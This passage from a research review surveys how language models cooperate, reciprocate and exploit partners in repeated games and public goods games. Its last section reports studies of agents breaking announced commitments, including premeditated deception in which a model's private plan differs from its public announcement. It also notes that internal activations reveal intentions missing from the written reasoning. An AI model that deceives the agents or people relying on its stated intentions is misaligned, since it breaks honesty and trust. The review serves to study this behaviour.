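Llama's result is the hardest to reconcile with other evidence. Llama 3.3 70B nearly always cooperated after its partner had in Pal and colleagues' five-question test, but it rarely did in Affonso's games. A bias towards the letter L could explain the difference, since Affonso randomized the letters, but the two studies also used different games and allowed different amounts of randomness.

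#### Developers and generations

Affonso tested sixteen mostly smaller models against programs and against one another, with five trials per pairing. Nine larger models played only against programs, with one trial each. Comparisons between generations are fairest within each group:

| Models, oldest first | Opponents | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | Models and programs | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
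| GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano | Models and programs | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | Models and programs | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | Programs | 53.7%, 23.0%, 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | Programs | 56.2%, 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Programs | 69.0%, 70.4%, 70.9%, 71.5% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, while Google's became much more cooperative. The larger models show no such trend. Cooperation fell with GPT-5.3 but mostly recovered with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. The paper's headline figure, a 33-fold fall at OpenAI, compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation fell eightfold.

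Comparisons between the two groups are riskier. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%, a difference the paper attributes to model capability. But opponents cooperated in 72% of the rounds that preceded Opus's moves and in only 50% of those that preceded Haiku's. If Haiku had faced opponents as cooperative as Opus's, and had responded to cooperation and defection at the same rates as before, it would have cooperated 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%, compared with 68% for Opus. Nearly half the gap could therefore come from how often each model's opponents cooperated. This correction is rough because a model's own moves influence how cooperative its opponents are.

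#### The last round

The prompts gave the number of rounds, so the models could identify the last round, when defecting carried no risk of retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in that round, and GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47.1% in round nine to 1.5% in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6's rate hardly changed, from 55.6% to 56.9%, and Sonnet 4.6's stayed at 58.9%. Sonnet 4.5's fell from 60.9% to 32.2%.

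Opus's final-round cooperation rate was 57%, but many of the programs were defecting by then, and tit-for-tat wouldn't have cooperated with them either. Opus seems to have kept reciprocating as though more rounds would follow. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that they may simply not have applied backward induction. Under either explanation, a partner can rely on a reciprocator that ignores the end of the game in the last round, unlike one that tracks it.

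### The model's picture of its opponent

A model can fail to reciprocate because it isn't inclined to or because it has misread its opponent. Chaipat Tirapongprasert and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes by examining the internal workings of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before choosing. It played 50 games against each of five programs, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, but every game lasted thirty rounds. At those odds, only about one game in 31,000 would last that long.

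The team cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions about which of the five strategies the opponent was using and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer instead of the answer it wrote. They also did this before the first sentence, and comparing those probabilities with the ones after the last sentence showed how the reasoning had changed them.

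| Opponent | Correct identification, before → after | Probability of best move, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defect | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's moves against four opponents but halved its chance of making the best move against tit-for-tat, the opponent that most rewards reciprocity. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model misidentified its opponent, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning. In one such round, it settled on tit-for-tat, then reread an old defection in the history and abandoned that answer over the next few sentences.

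The model's own defections made tit-for-tat harder to distinguish from always defect. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so every run of mutual defection began with a defection by the model. The model saw only the previous ten rounds, so after ten rounds of mutual defection it could not tell from its prompt which of the two strategies it was facing. It could have found out by cooperating once, giving up 1 point. With a 70% chance of continuing after each round, cooperating from then on would earn an average of 7 points against tit-for-tat, compared with 3.3 for continued defection. Instead, the model's average probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

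The good result against grim trigger overstates how well the model played. Defection is the best move once grim trigger has started punishing, but the model had set off the punishment itself by defecting. Against the random player, the model usually made the best move without knowing whom it faced, because it tended to defect when unsure. The same habit lowers its payoff against a reciprocator.

The model's belief about its opponent helps predict its move. It was more likely to cooperate in rounds where it recognized tit-for-tat. Against all five programs, changes in the belief within a single stretch of reasoning predicted later changes in the intended move better than the other way around. The belief settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against always defect and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat, while the choice of move settled only at about 98%. This order is consistent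 with the belief shaping the move, but something else in the reasoning could drive both.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also decoded words from the model's internal activations. In a round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in the activations 605 tokens (words or word fragments) before the model wrote it. Words such as "forever" and "permanent" often appeared internally in rounds where the model never wrote them, so the written reasoning is an incomplete record. Words about punishment were most common with the random player and the two programs that retaliate, but they also appeared in more than half of the reasoning segments against the two programs that never react, so they reveal little about any particular move. The team leaves for later work a test of whether removing these concepts changes the move.

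Recognizing an opponent's strategy better doesn't always lead to more cooperation. This model exploited an opponent that always cooperated more often as it became more certain of the opponent's strategy, and GPT-4 defected throughout once it had an exact description of its opponent. But in games against 195 people, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached joint cooperation slightly more often if it first predicted the other player's move. Knowing how an opponent plays helps a model reciprocate if the opponent responds to its moves, but also helps it exploit an opponent that doesn't.

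### Training models to reciprocate

Developers can also try to train reciprocity into a model. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model learns to raise its own score while playing others that are also learning. Several open models learned to play greedily in all three games tested: a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels, a game about dividing items, and a version of the dividing game with messages. Models trained this way could also exploit a much larger OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, when the larger model ran with little reasoning.

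Rewarding a model for the two players' combined score is a flawed remedy because it favors cooperation whatever the partner does. At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. A model that learns to maximize this total will always cooperate, and a selfish partner can exploit it indefinitely.

Piche and colleagues instead adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. The *advantage* of a move is how much better it turned out than the alternatives on average. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to the player's own advantage, A¹ₜ. The new method replaces this with

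A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ(γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …),

where A²ₜ is the opponent's advantage in the current round, β sets the strength of the extra term and γ, a number below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. If the player has been doing well, the sum in brackets is positive, and training favours moves that help the opponent. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative, and training favours moves that hurt the opponent.

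This can lead training to encourage punishment even when punishing lowers the player's own score. Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the player's advantage was −2 in the previous round and 0 before that, and punishing now has an advantage of −1 for the player and −3 for the opponent. Ordinary training would discourage the punishment, but here the total is −1 + 0.9 × (−3) × 0.9 × (−2) = 3.86, so training encourages it. As tit-for-tat showed, a player that maximizes only its own points often has reason to skip this kind of retaliation.

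The trained models achieved higher joint payoffs in all three games and punished greedy players. They had trained only against current and earlier versions of themselves, so greedy opponents were unfamiliar. In a harder test, the team froze a trained model and let an ordinary learner train against it. The learner failed to exploit the model and became more cooperative, which is good evidence that the model resists exploitation. Greedy opponents are less useful for testing forgiveness, because that requires a partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating.

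### Partners that also adapt

Only one of the two players was learning in that final test, and in games against programs the opponent's rule never changes. It is therefore hard to predict from such games how two adaptive agents will treat each other. For example, Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 always cooperated in the first round, then cooperated 92.8% of the time after the opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the opponent defected. If those rates fully described its later play, cooperation between two copies of Opus would fall gradually from 100% in round one to about 59% in round ten.

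But the larger Claude models also cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma with the program that always cooperates. On that evidence, two copies of Opus should cooperate throughout, because neither would ever see a defection. Both predictions come from the same study, in which Opus never played itself or any other model.

The small DeepSeek model defected early against tit-for-tat, then misread the retaliation as permanent. Tit-for-tat would have returned to cooperation once the model did. If two copies of the model played each other, both might make this mistake, each taking the other's defections as proof that cooperating is pointless.

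## Play among language models, in pairs and in groups

Two models that cooperate for ten rounds may be reciprocating, or each may be repeating its opening move or predicting that the other will make the same choice. These explanations imply the same moves until one of them defects, and when both players are models, the experimenter no longer controls when that happens.

### Copies playing each other

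In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, five models each played ten-round games against a copy of itself. The prompt, written in one of five languages, gave the length of the game and the payoffs, which were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 multiplied by a factor between 0.01 and 1,000. It also described each player as either cooperative or selfish, without revealing the partner's description. The version revised later in 2026 covers 10,000 games. In the table, reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move on the chance of cooperating, and persistence is the effect of the player's own last move.

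| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Cooperation across the ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 37–45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 44–68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 68–87% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 27–91% |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | 40–49% |

All five models' choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's. Four of the models reciprocated, but weakly compared with tit-for-tat, which would score 1 for reciprocity. The fifth, Qwen, was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated than after it had defected. The same was true of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a sixth model that appears only in the appendix.

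Claude's persistence is only slightly higher than its reciprocity, and the difference may come from pooling the "cooperative" and "selfish" players, which can inflate persistence but not reciprocity. If a player ignores the past, cooperates at an average rate m, and has a gap of 2d between its rates under the two instructions, its measured persistence will be d²/(m(1 − m)). Claude's gap was about 21 percentage points at most scales, which gives roughly 0.04, nearly all of the difference. For Grok, the same calculation accounts for well under half of the measured persistence.

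Persistence is easy to mistake for reciprocity when both players open by cooperating. Two players who always repeat their own last move will then cooperate to the end, as two tit-for-tat players would. The difference shows if one of them defects by accident, here in round three:

| Rule both players follow | Player who slips | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C D C | C C C D C D |
| Repeat own last move | C C D D D D | C C C C C C |

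The tit-for-tat partner retaliates. The partner who repeats its own move goes on earning nothing, and the player who slipped never makes amends.

The effect of the payoff scale is consistent with this. Rescaling the penalties changed Grok's cooperation rate by 64 points, and much of that change was already present in round one. Grok's cooperation rate in that round, before it had any history to respond to, varied by 76 points across the scales, and its rate in later rounds varied by 62. A model that chooses its first move according to the size of the penalties and then tends to repeat its own moves will look like a committed cooperator in one version of the game and a committed defector in another.

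Claude Haiku 4.5 also looks less reciprocal here than it did against programs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* classed all its Claude models as strict reciprocators, meaning that their cooperation rate was more than 50 points higher after a partner cooperated than after it defected. Haiku's comparable gap here is 24 points. The drop doesn't show that Haiku treats copies of itself differently from programs, because the studies also differed in other ways. They measured reciprocity slightly differently, and the interrogation story, the personality instructions and the five languages may all have weakened the response here.

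### Tournaments with changing populations

In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments that included both language models and programs. Six of them started with 24 agents: two copies each of ten programs, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Every agent played every other. Types that scored above average then gained copies, and low-scoring types lost them. This continued for five phases. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last, with a cap of thirty rounds.

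The seventh tournament had four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a "Bayesian" program, which estimates its opponent's strategy and plays the best reply to it. All the models are now old, and the researchers ran each tournament only once.

| Tournament | Google model | OpenAI model | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10% | 63% | 81% | – |
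| The same models, 25% | 47% | 80% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, 10% | 85% | 88% | – |
| The same models, 25% | 77% | 87% | – |
| The same models, 75% | 2% | 96% | – |
| The same models, 10%, random player put back each phase | 84% | 87% | – |
| Three models, two programs, 10% | 93% | 96% | 96% |

The models differed most in the 75% tournament, where the continuation probability is 0.25, below the 0.5 that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation at these payoffs. Against a grim-trigger player, always defecting earns an expected 5.3 points, compared with 4 for cooperating. Gemini almost always defected and finished with 16 of the 24 places, while GPT-4o mini cooperated and was eliminated by the third phase.

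GPT-4o mini's cooperation in that tournament appears to have been conditional, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as unconditional. In their data, it retaliated in five of the six cases where a partner had just exploited it and the game continued. Games lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so most of its moves were opening moves, made before it had anything to respond to. It failed to adjust those openings to the short games.

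The models' responses also changed with the other players in the tournament. The table compares two tournaments with the same 10% chance of ending and gives each model's cooperation rate after each outcome. Each outcome lists the model's own move first.

| Model | Other players | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly programs | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly models | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
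| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly programs | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly models | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mostly models | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |

GPT-4o mini forgave a defection three times as often in the second tournament, although the payoffs and the chance of the game ending were the same. A player with a fixed strategy based only on the previous round would not change like this, so the model must have been responding to earlier rounds too. For example, it may be more likely to forgive a defection after a long run of cooperation than one from a partner who defects half the time.

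Gemini's higher cooperation rate in the last tournament may not reflect a change in its behaviour. Gemini cooperated after 99% of mutually cooperative rounds in both tournaments, and more cooperative partners would have produced more of those rounds, raising its overall rate. The paper instead takes the higher rate as a sign that Gemini recognized more sophisticated opponents and decided to cooperate with them.

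In the first six tournaments, each model agent initially faced 20 programs and only three other model agents, so those results provide little evidence about how models treat each other. Even in the seventh, eight of each agent's 19 initial opponents were programs. Still, the high cooperation in the seventh tournament is the best evidence in the study that models from different companies can sustain cooperation over fairly long games.

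### Reasons the models gave

The models wrote a short rationale before each of almost 32,000 moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other models label a tenth of these rationales for whether they mentioned the game's length and whether they discussed the opponent's strategy. Both companies' models discussed the opponent in about three-quarters of their rationales. Gemini mentioned the game's length more often than the OpenAI models did, in 95% of rationales compared with 76% by one of the paper's counts. The difference was greatest in the 75% tournament, where Gemini mentioned it in 146 of 148 labelled rationales and GPT-4o mini in three of ten.

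Models that mentioned the horizon didn't always use it sensibly. In one rationale, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end, then cooperated to build trust for later rounds. Gemini calculated that a game with a 75% chance of ending would last four rounds on average, instead of 1.33, and cooperated, citing tit-for-tat. A game averages four rounds when the chance of continuing is 75%, and tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation at that probability, so Gemini's move fits its mistaken figure but not the correct one.

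Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' reasoning shapes their moves, based on such cases and on correlations between what the models wrote and what they did. Gemini's error is good evidence, but it is a single case. The correlations are weaker evidence. After a defection, the OpenAI models retaliated 76% of the time when their rationale discussed the opponent's strategy and never when it didn't. But the decision to retaliate could come first and lead the model to write about its opponent. A more direct test of whether the text affects the move would be to edit the rationale, for instance by correcting the expected length, and then ask for the move.

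The labels are also less precise than they look, because the two labelling models used different criteria for whether a rationale discussed the opponent's strategy. One required the rationale to propose a type of opponent, such as a tit-for-tat player, while the other accepted any reaction to past moves. A player can reciprocate by reacting to past moves, without identifying the opponent's type.

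### Expecting the same choice

A model may cooperate with a similar agent because it expects both of them to make the same choice. If their moves are certain to match, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 3 points to each player, and mutual defection, worth 1. If their moves match only with probability m, cooperating earns 3m on average and defecting earns m + 5(1 − m), so cooperating is better when m exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is good reasoning, since cooperating doesn't cause the partner to cooperate. But a model could reason this way, or act as if it did, without reciprocating at all.

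Models sometimes appear to cooperate more with copies of themselves. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, written for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Cuhel, Za and Panos found evidence in seven frontier models that this depended on whether the model inferred that the other agent's choices would correlate with its own, not on the other agent's identity. The models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other agent's choices correlated with their own.

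This comparison separates correlation from identity, but separating correlation from reciprocity takes another test. The experimenter has to vary the partner's similarity and its ability to respond independently of each other:

| Situation | Player who relies on matching choices | Player who reciprocates for the sake of later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Single round with a similar partner | Cooperates | Defects |
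| Long game with an unrelated program that plays tit-for-tat | Defects | Cooperates |

Planting a defection is a less decisive test when the players are copies. A reciprocator would retaliate, but a player that cooperated because it expected its copy to make the same choice might also stop cooperating, since the defection is evidence that the two don't choose alike.

Existing results give some support to both explanations. Several models reciprocate with programs that they have no reason to regard as similar, so matching choices can't explain all of the cooperation. In the ten-round games of Pal and colleagues, four of five models cooperated in a round they knew was the last, when cooperating could no longer encourage the other player to cooperate later. They did so with other models as well as with copies of themselves, though they may have expected other models to make the same choice too.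 The payoff-scaling study paired each model only with itself, so it can't show how much of the cooperation depended on similarity.

### Why groups are harder

Researchers usually study groups with a repeated version of the public goods game that Fischbacher and colleagues gave their students. With the same payoffs, each of the four members earns 32 tokens a round if all contribute their full 20 tokens. A member who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything earns 44, and each member earns 20 if nobody contributes. Grim trigger for groups, in which everyone stops contributing after any member fails to, can therefore sustain cooperation if δ is at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 1/2.

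Threatening to withhold contributions is a cruder deterrent in a group than between two players, because it also hurts members who contributed. If one member responds to a free rider by withholding 20 tokens, the free rider and each of the contributors lose 8 tokens. The contributors may then withhold their own tokens in response. Mistakes are also more frequent in a group. If each move has a 1% chance of being a mistake, four players get through ten rounds without one 67% of the time, compared with 82% for two players. Each member must also decide what to match, such as the average contribution, the lowest contribution or what the majority does.

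Huynh and colleagues built a small version of this game in December 2025. Three agents each chose whether to contribute 10 points or keep them, and the game multiplied the contributions by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 before dividing them equally. An agent that contributes 10 points gets back 3.7 of them at 1.1, a loss of 6.3, and 9.7 at 2.9, a loss of only 0.3. The agents played ten rounds in English or Vietnamese and knew the length in advance. Across this game and a two-player prisoner's dilemma, Huynh and colleagues report that cooperation varied with the incentives and the language, and that agents moved towards defection near the end. Agents that know when a game ends may defect in the last rounds only because no one can punish them afterwards, so this decline doesn't show that they were responding to one another's contributions.

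### Contributions that don't fall

People usually start by contributing about half of their endowment and give less as the game goes on. In August 2026, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* compared this pattern with groups of four copies of the same model, using the payoffs above and ten rounds. It tested twelve open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, eleven of which completed enough runs of this game:

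| Group members | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People, from earlier studies | 50% | 15% |
| Simulated conditional cooperators | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 50% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 53% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 78% |
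| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |

Eight of the eleven models started close to the human level of contributions, but none finished close to it. Only Qwen3 32B reproduced the human decline, and it started so low that its contributions had little room to fall. The simulated conditional cooperator, a program based on the contribution tables that Fischbacher and colleagues collected from students, matched the human pattern much better. A second program, which learned from its own payoffs, lowered its contributions by only 3 points, so not every adaptive rule produces the human decline.

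The same models' play in pairs makes their group contributions look even less like conditional cooperation. Qwen3 4B contributed everything in every round of the group game but never cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3 32B did roughly the reverse, cooperating in 95% of rounds in pairs and contributing almost nothing in groups. A general willingness to cooperate with cooperators would not produce either combination, so the models seem to have had a separate habit for each game.

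Small changes to the prompt could break these habits. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3 14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 points and Llama 3.1's by 40. In the benchmark's altered prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always earns more, Qwen3 32B cooperated in rounds one to nine but defected in 32% of final rounds, which seems to be a pattern carried over from familiar versions of the game.

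In another version, members could see each other's contributions and then spend 1 point to remove 3 from a member of their choice. This should avoid hurting cooperators along with free riders, and it tends to raise contributions in human groups. Among the models, it lowered final contributions in four of the nine cases the benchmark could compare, by as much as 53% of the endowment. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls, but this doesn't show that punishment caused them, because members also have more to punish when contributions are already falling.

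These models are much smaller than current frontier systems, and the benchmark doesn't establish how larger models behave. It does show that realistic play in the first round doesn't predict realistic play in the tenth.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested larger models in games of seven agents. Each round, the agents joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions, then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them among its members. The researchers ran the fifteen-round games between January and March 2025. A free rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer in a round.

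| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Joined the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

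The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All five contributed less on average than every conventional model, and the paper concludes that reasoning can undermine cooperation. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's reasoning models also differ from Llama and DeepSeek V3 in other ways, so the best comparison is between the three settings of o3-mini, where only the amount of reasoning changes. As reasoning increased, average contributions rose, while free-riding first fell and then rose. The high setting and o1-preview each had only one run, so neither figure is reliable.

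Other results are also inconsistent. In the August 2026 benchmark, an instruction to reason step by step cut Qwen3 8B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 99 points. But in tests by Pal and colleagues, GPT-5 cooperated for nine of the ten rounds with every partner.

Changes in contributions over the game are more informative about reciprocity than the averages. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns. The conventional models gave more as the game went on. Contributions from o1-mini fell to zero, which resembles the human decline, while o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort switched between cooperating and defecting. At its two lower settings, o3-mini gave about 10 tokens whatever happened.

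The written reasoning suggests that o1-mini's contributions fell for a different reason than human players' did. In one round it wrote that the others had been contributing around 10 tokens and that it would earn most by contributing nothing. A conditional cooperator would have treated the others' contributions as a reason to contribute. Contributions can fall because free riders stop pretending to cooperate, as well as because cooperators lose faith in the others.

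Models in the sanctioning group also used rewards more often than punishments. People in the original human experiment used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model used more than 0.88. Llama did well enough with this approach, contributing slightly more than the human average of 18.3 tokens, but groups of copies that all contribute have few free riders to deter, so a mixed group would be a harder test. Members could not exchange messages, so they could not agree on a target before contributing.

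### The level-k account

In June 2026, Teo offered a general explanation for steady contributions based on level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the standard example, players choose a number between 0 and 100, trying to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Level-0 players guess 50 on average, level-1 players guess 33 and level-2 players guess 22. People can move up a level as they learn how others play, but Teo argues that language models don't. On this account, a model recognizes the kind of game, retrieves a way of playing it from training, and sticks to that throughout.

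The evidence comes from Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, tested under 360 combinations of settings. At every size, contributions in the public goods game rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described an indefinite game than when it stated a fixed length. The model also kept contributing in an announced last round, so Teo concludes that it had learned to associate indefinite games with cooperation rather than working out what each round required.

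The claim that play is static fits these results better than the level-k label. In a single round of the public goods game, contributing nothing earns the most points whatever the others do, so every self-interested player from level 1 upwards should contribute nothing. Teo measures depth by how strongly a model's stated contribution rises with the others' average. This is a measure of conditional cooperation, which a player can practise without reasoning about others' thinking. The guessing game results don't support a simple link between depth and model size either, since the 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.4 at every temperature, above the human average of about 37.

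Larger and newer models also do not fit the pattern: GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both switched to defection in a known last round. The account may describe small models of the Qwen 2.5 generation well but not current ones.

### When steady contributions count as evidence

Steady contributions in a group can be evidence against conditional cooperation if the members' stated rules predict a decline. Suppose a model's stated rule is to give 70% of the others' average contribution. If four copies start at 10 tokens and follow that rule, they will give 7 tokens in round two and only 0.4 in round ten. If they still give 10 in round ten, they aren't following the rule. Contributions by the simulated conditional cooperators in the August benchmark declined for this kind of reason. They fell from 48% to 7%, which is equivalent to each member giving about 81% of the previous round's average.

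Some conditional rules don't predict a decline in contributions. Rules that add a fixed amount to a share of the others' average can avoid one, and so does exact matching, which keeps the group at its starting level. In a group that contributes everything from the first round, members also have no low contributions to respond to. Steady contributions in a group of copies are therefore weak evidence for or against conditional cooperation unless the full rule is known, not just its slope.

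Adding a programmed free rider would make it much easier to tell conditional from unconditional cooperation. Suppose three copies of a model start by giving 10 tokens and the fourth member always gives nothing. If each copy matches the average of the other three members, the copies will give 6.7 tokens in round two, 4.4 in round three and 0.3 in round ten. If they keep giving 10 instead, that would be strong evidence that the model cooperates unconditionally, even if its stated rule is reciprocal. The free rider could also switch to giving 10 tokens halfway through, to test whether the copies raise their contributions again.

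## Announcing a move before making it

In most experiments so far, players could signal their intentions only through their moves. If agents also announce each move in advance, researchers can check whether they follow through. Under cheap-talk theory, a selfish player has no reason to keep a promise to cooperate in a single round. Several studies from 2026 tested whether language models keep such promises anyway.

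### Promises the models did not choose

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models in six one-round games with three to five players.

| Game | Choice | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2, and everyone splits the bill |
| El Farol bar | Go or stay home | Going earns 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying home earns 0 |
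| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteering earns 0; not volunteering earns 1 if someone else volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| Tragedy of the commons | Catch 0–5 fish | Players keep their catch, but all get nothing if the total exceeds three fish per player |
| Public goods | Contribute 0–5 tokens | The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and splits them equally; players keep the rest |
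| Weakest link | Effort of 0–5 | Three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice the player's own |

In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it had publicly announced a certain action, listed what the others had announced, and asked for its actual choice. They assigned these announcements themselves so that every model faced the same situations.

The models broke their assigned announcements in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3 30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates partly reflect how the researchers assigned the announcements. GPT-5 broke 50% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma and 83% in the public goods game. Half of the assigned announcements in the diner's dilemma were selfish, as were one in six in the public goods game, so a player that always made the selfish choice would have the same rates as GPT-5.

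Departing from an announced move can also help the group. Suppose three people fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. Two have announced that they will catch four each, and the third has announced two. If all three keep their word, they catch ten and get nothing. If the third catches only one, that person breaks a promise but saves the lake and earns a point.

Shi and colleagues sorted the broken announcements by who would gain if everyone else kept their word. Models broke their announcements in 72.9% of the cases where doing so would benefit them without hurting the group, 38.4% of those where it would benefit them but hurt the group, and 27.7% of those where it would lose them points but help the group. Llama 3.3 70B often did the last of these in the five-player diner's dilemma. It broke six of its ten assigned announcements, five of them by ordering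 the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate the models' explanations for 20,428 broken announcements. About half of the explanations didn't mention the announcement, and the share ranged from 19% for Qwen3 235B to 83% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers conclude that models mostly maximize their payoffs without reflecting on the promise. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have considered the announcement and left it out. The models also had little reason to treat a promise as binding when someone else had made it for them.

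### Plans, announcements and actions

In July 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. Each round had four steps:

1. Each agent privately writes down the action it intends, what it will announce and how it will react to the others' announcements.
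2. The agents announce their actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses its action.
4. Each agent sees what everyone did and earned, then gives every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short assessment. These notes appear in its next planning prompt.

The study covered 126 conditions, with twenty games in each. Eighteen conditions used five copies of one model, and the other 108 mixed two models.

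An agent *breaks a commitment* if its action differs from its announcement. Comparing the announcement with the private plan as well gives four possibilities, shown here for the diner's dilemma:

| Type | Plan | Announcement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully honest | Expensive | Expensive | Expensive |
| Intended deception | Expensive | Cheap | Cheap |
| Impulsive deviation | Cheap | Cheap | Expensive |
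| Premeditated deception | Expensive | Cheap | Expensive |

The *premeditation rate* is the share of broken commitments in which the announcement already differed from the plan:

(cases where action ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / (cases where action ≠ announcement).

In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, GPT broke 29.2% of its commitments. Premeditated deception made up 1.3% of all cases and impulsive deviation 27.9%, so the premeditation rate was 1.3/29.2, or 4.5%. In games with six possible actions, the formula also counts an agent that planned to contribute 0, announced 5 and contributed 2, although the paper says it excludes such cases.

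### How often the models broke their word

The table gives the share of commitments broken in groups of five copies, with the first and tenth rounds in brackets.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% (90 → 92) | 26.7% (100 → 21) | 98.4% (96 → 98) |
| El Farol bar | 49.3% (46 → 43) | 36.6% (39 → 27) | 98.6% (100 → 99) |
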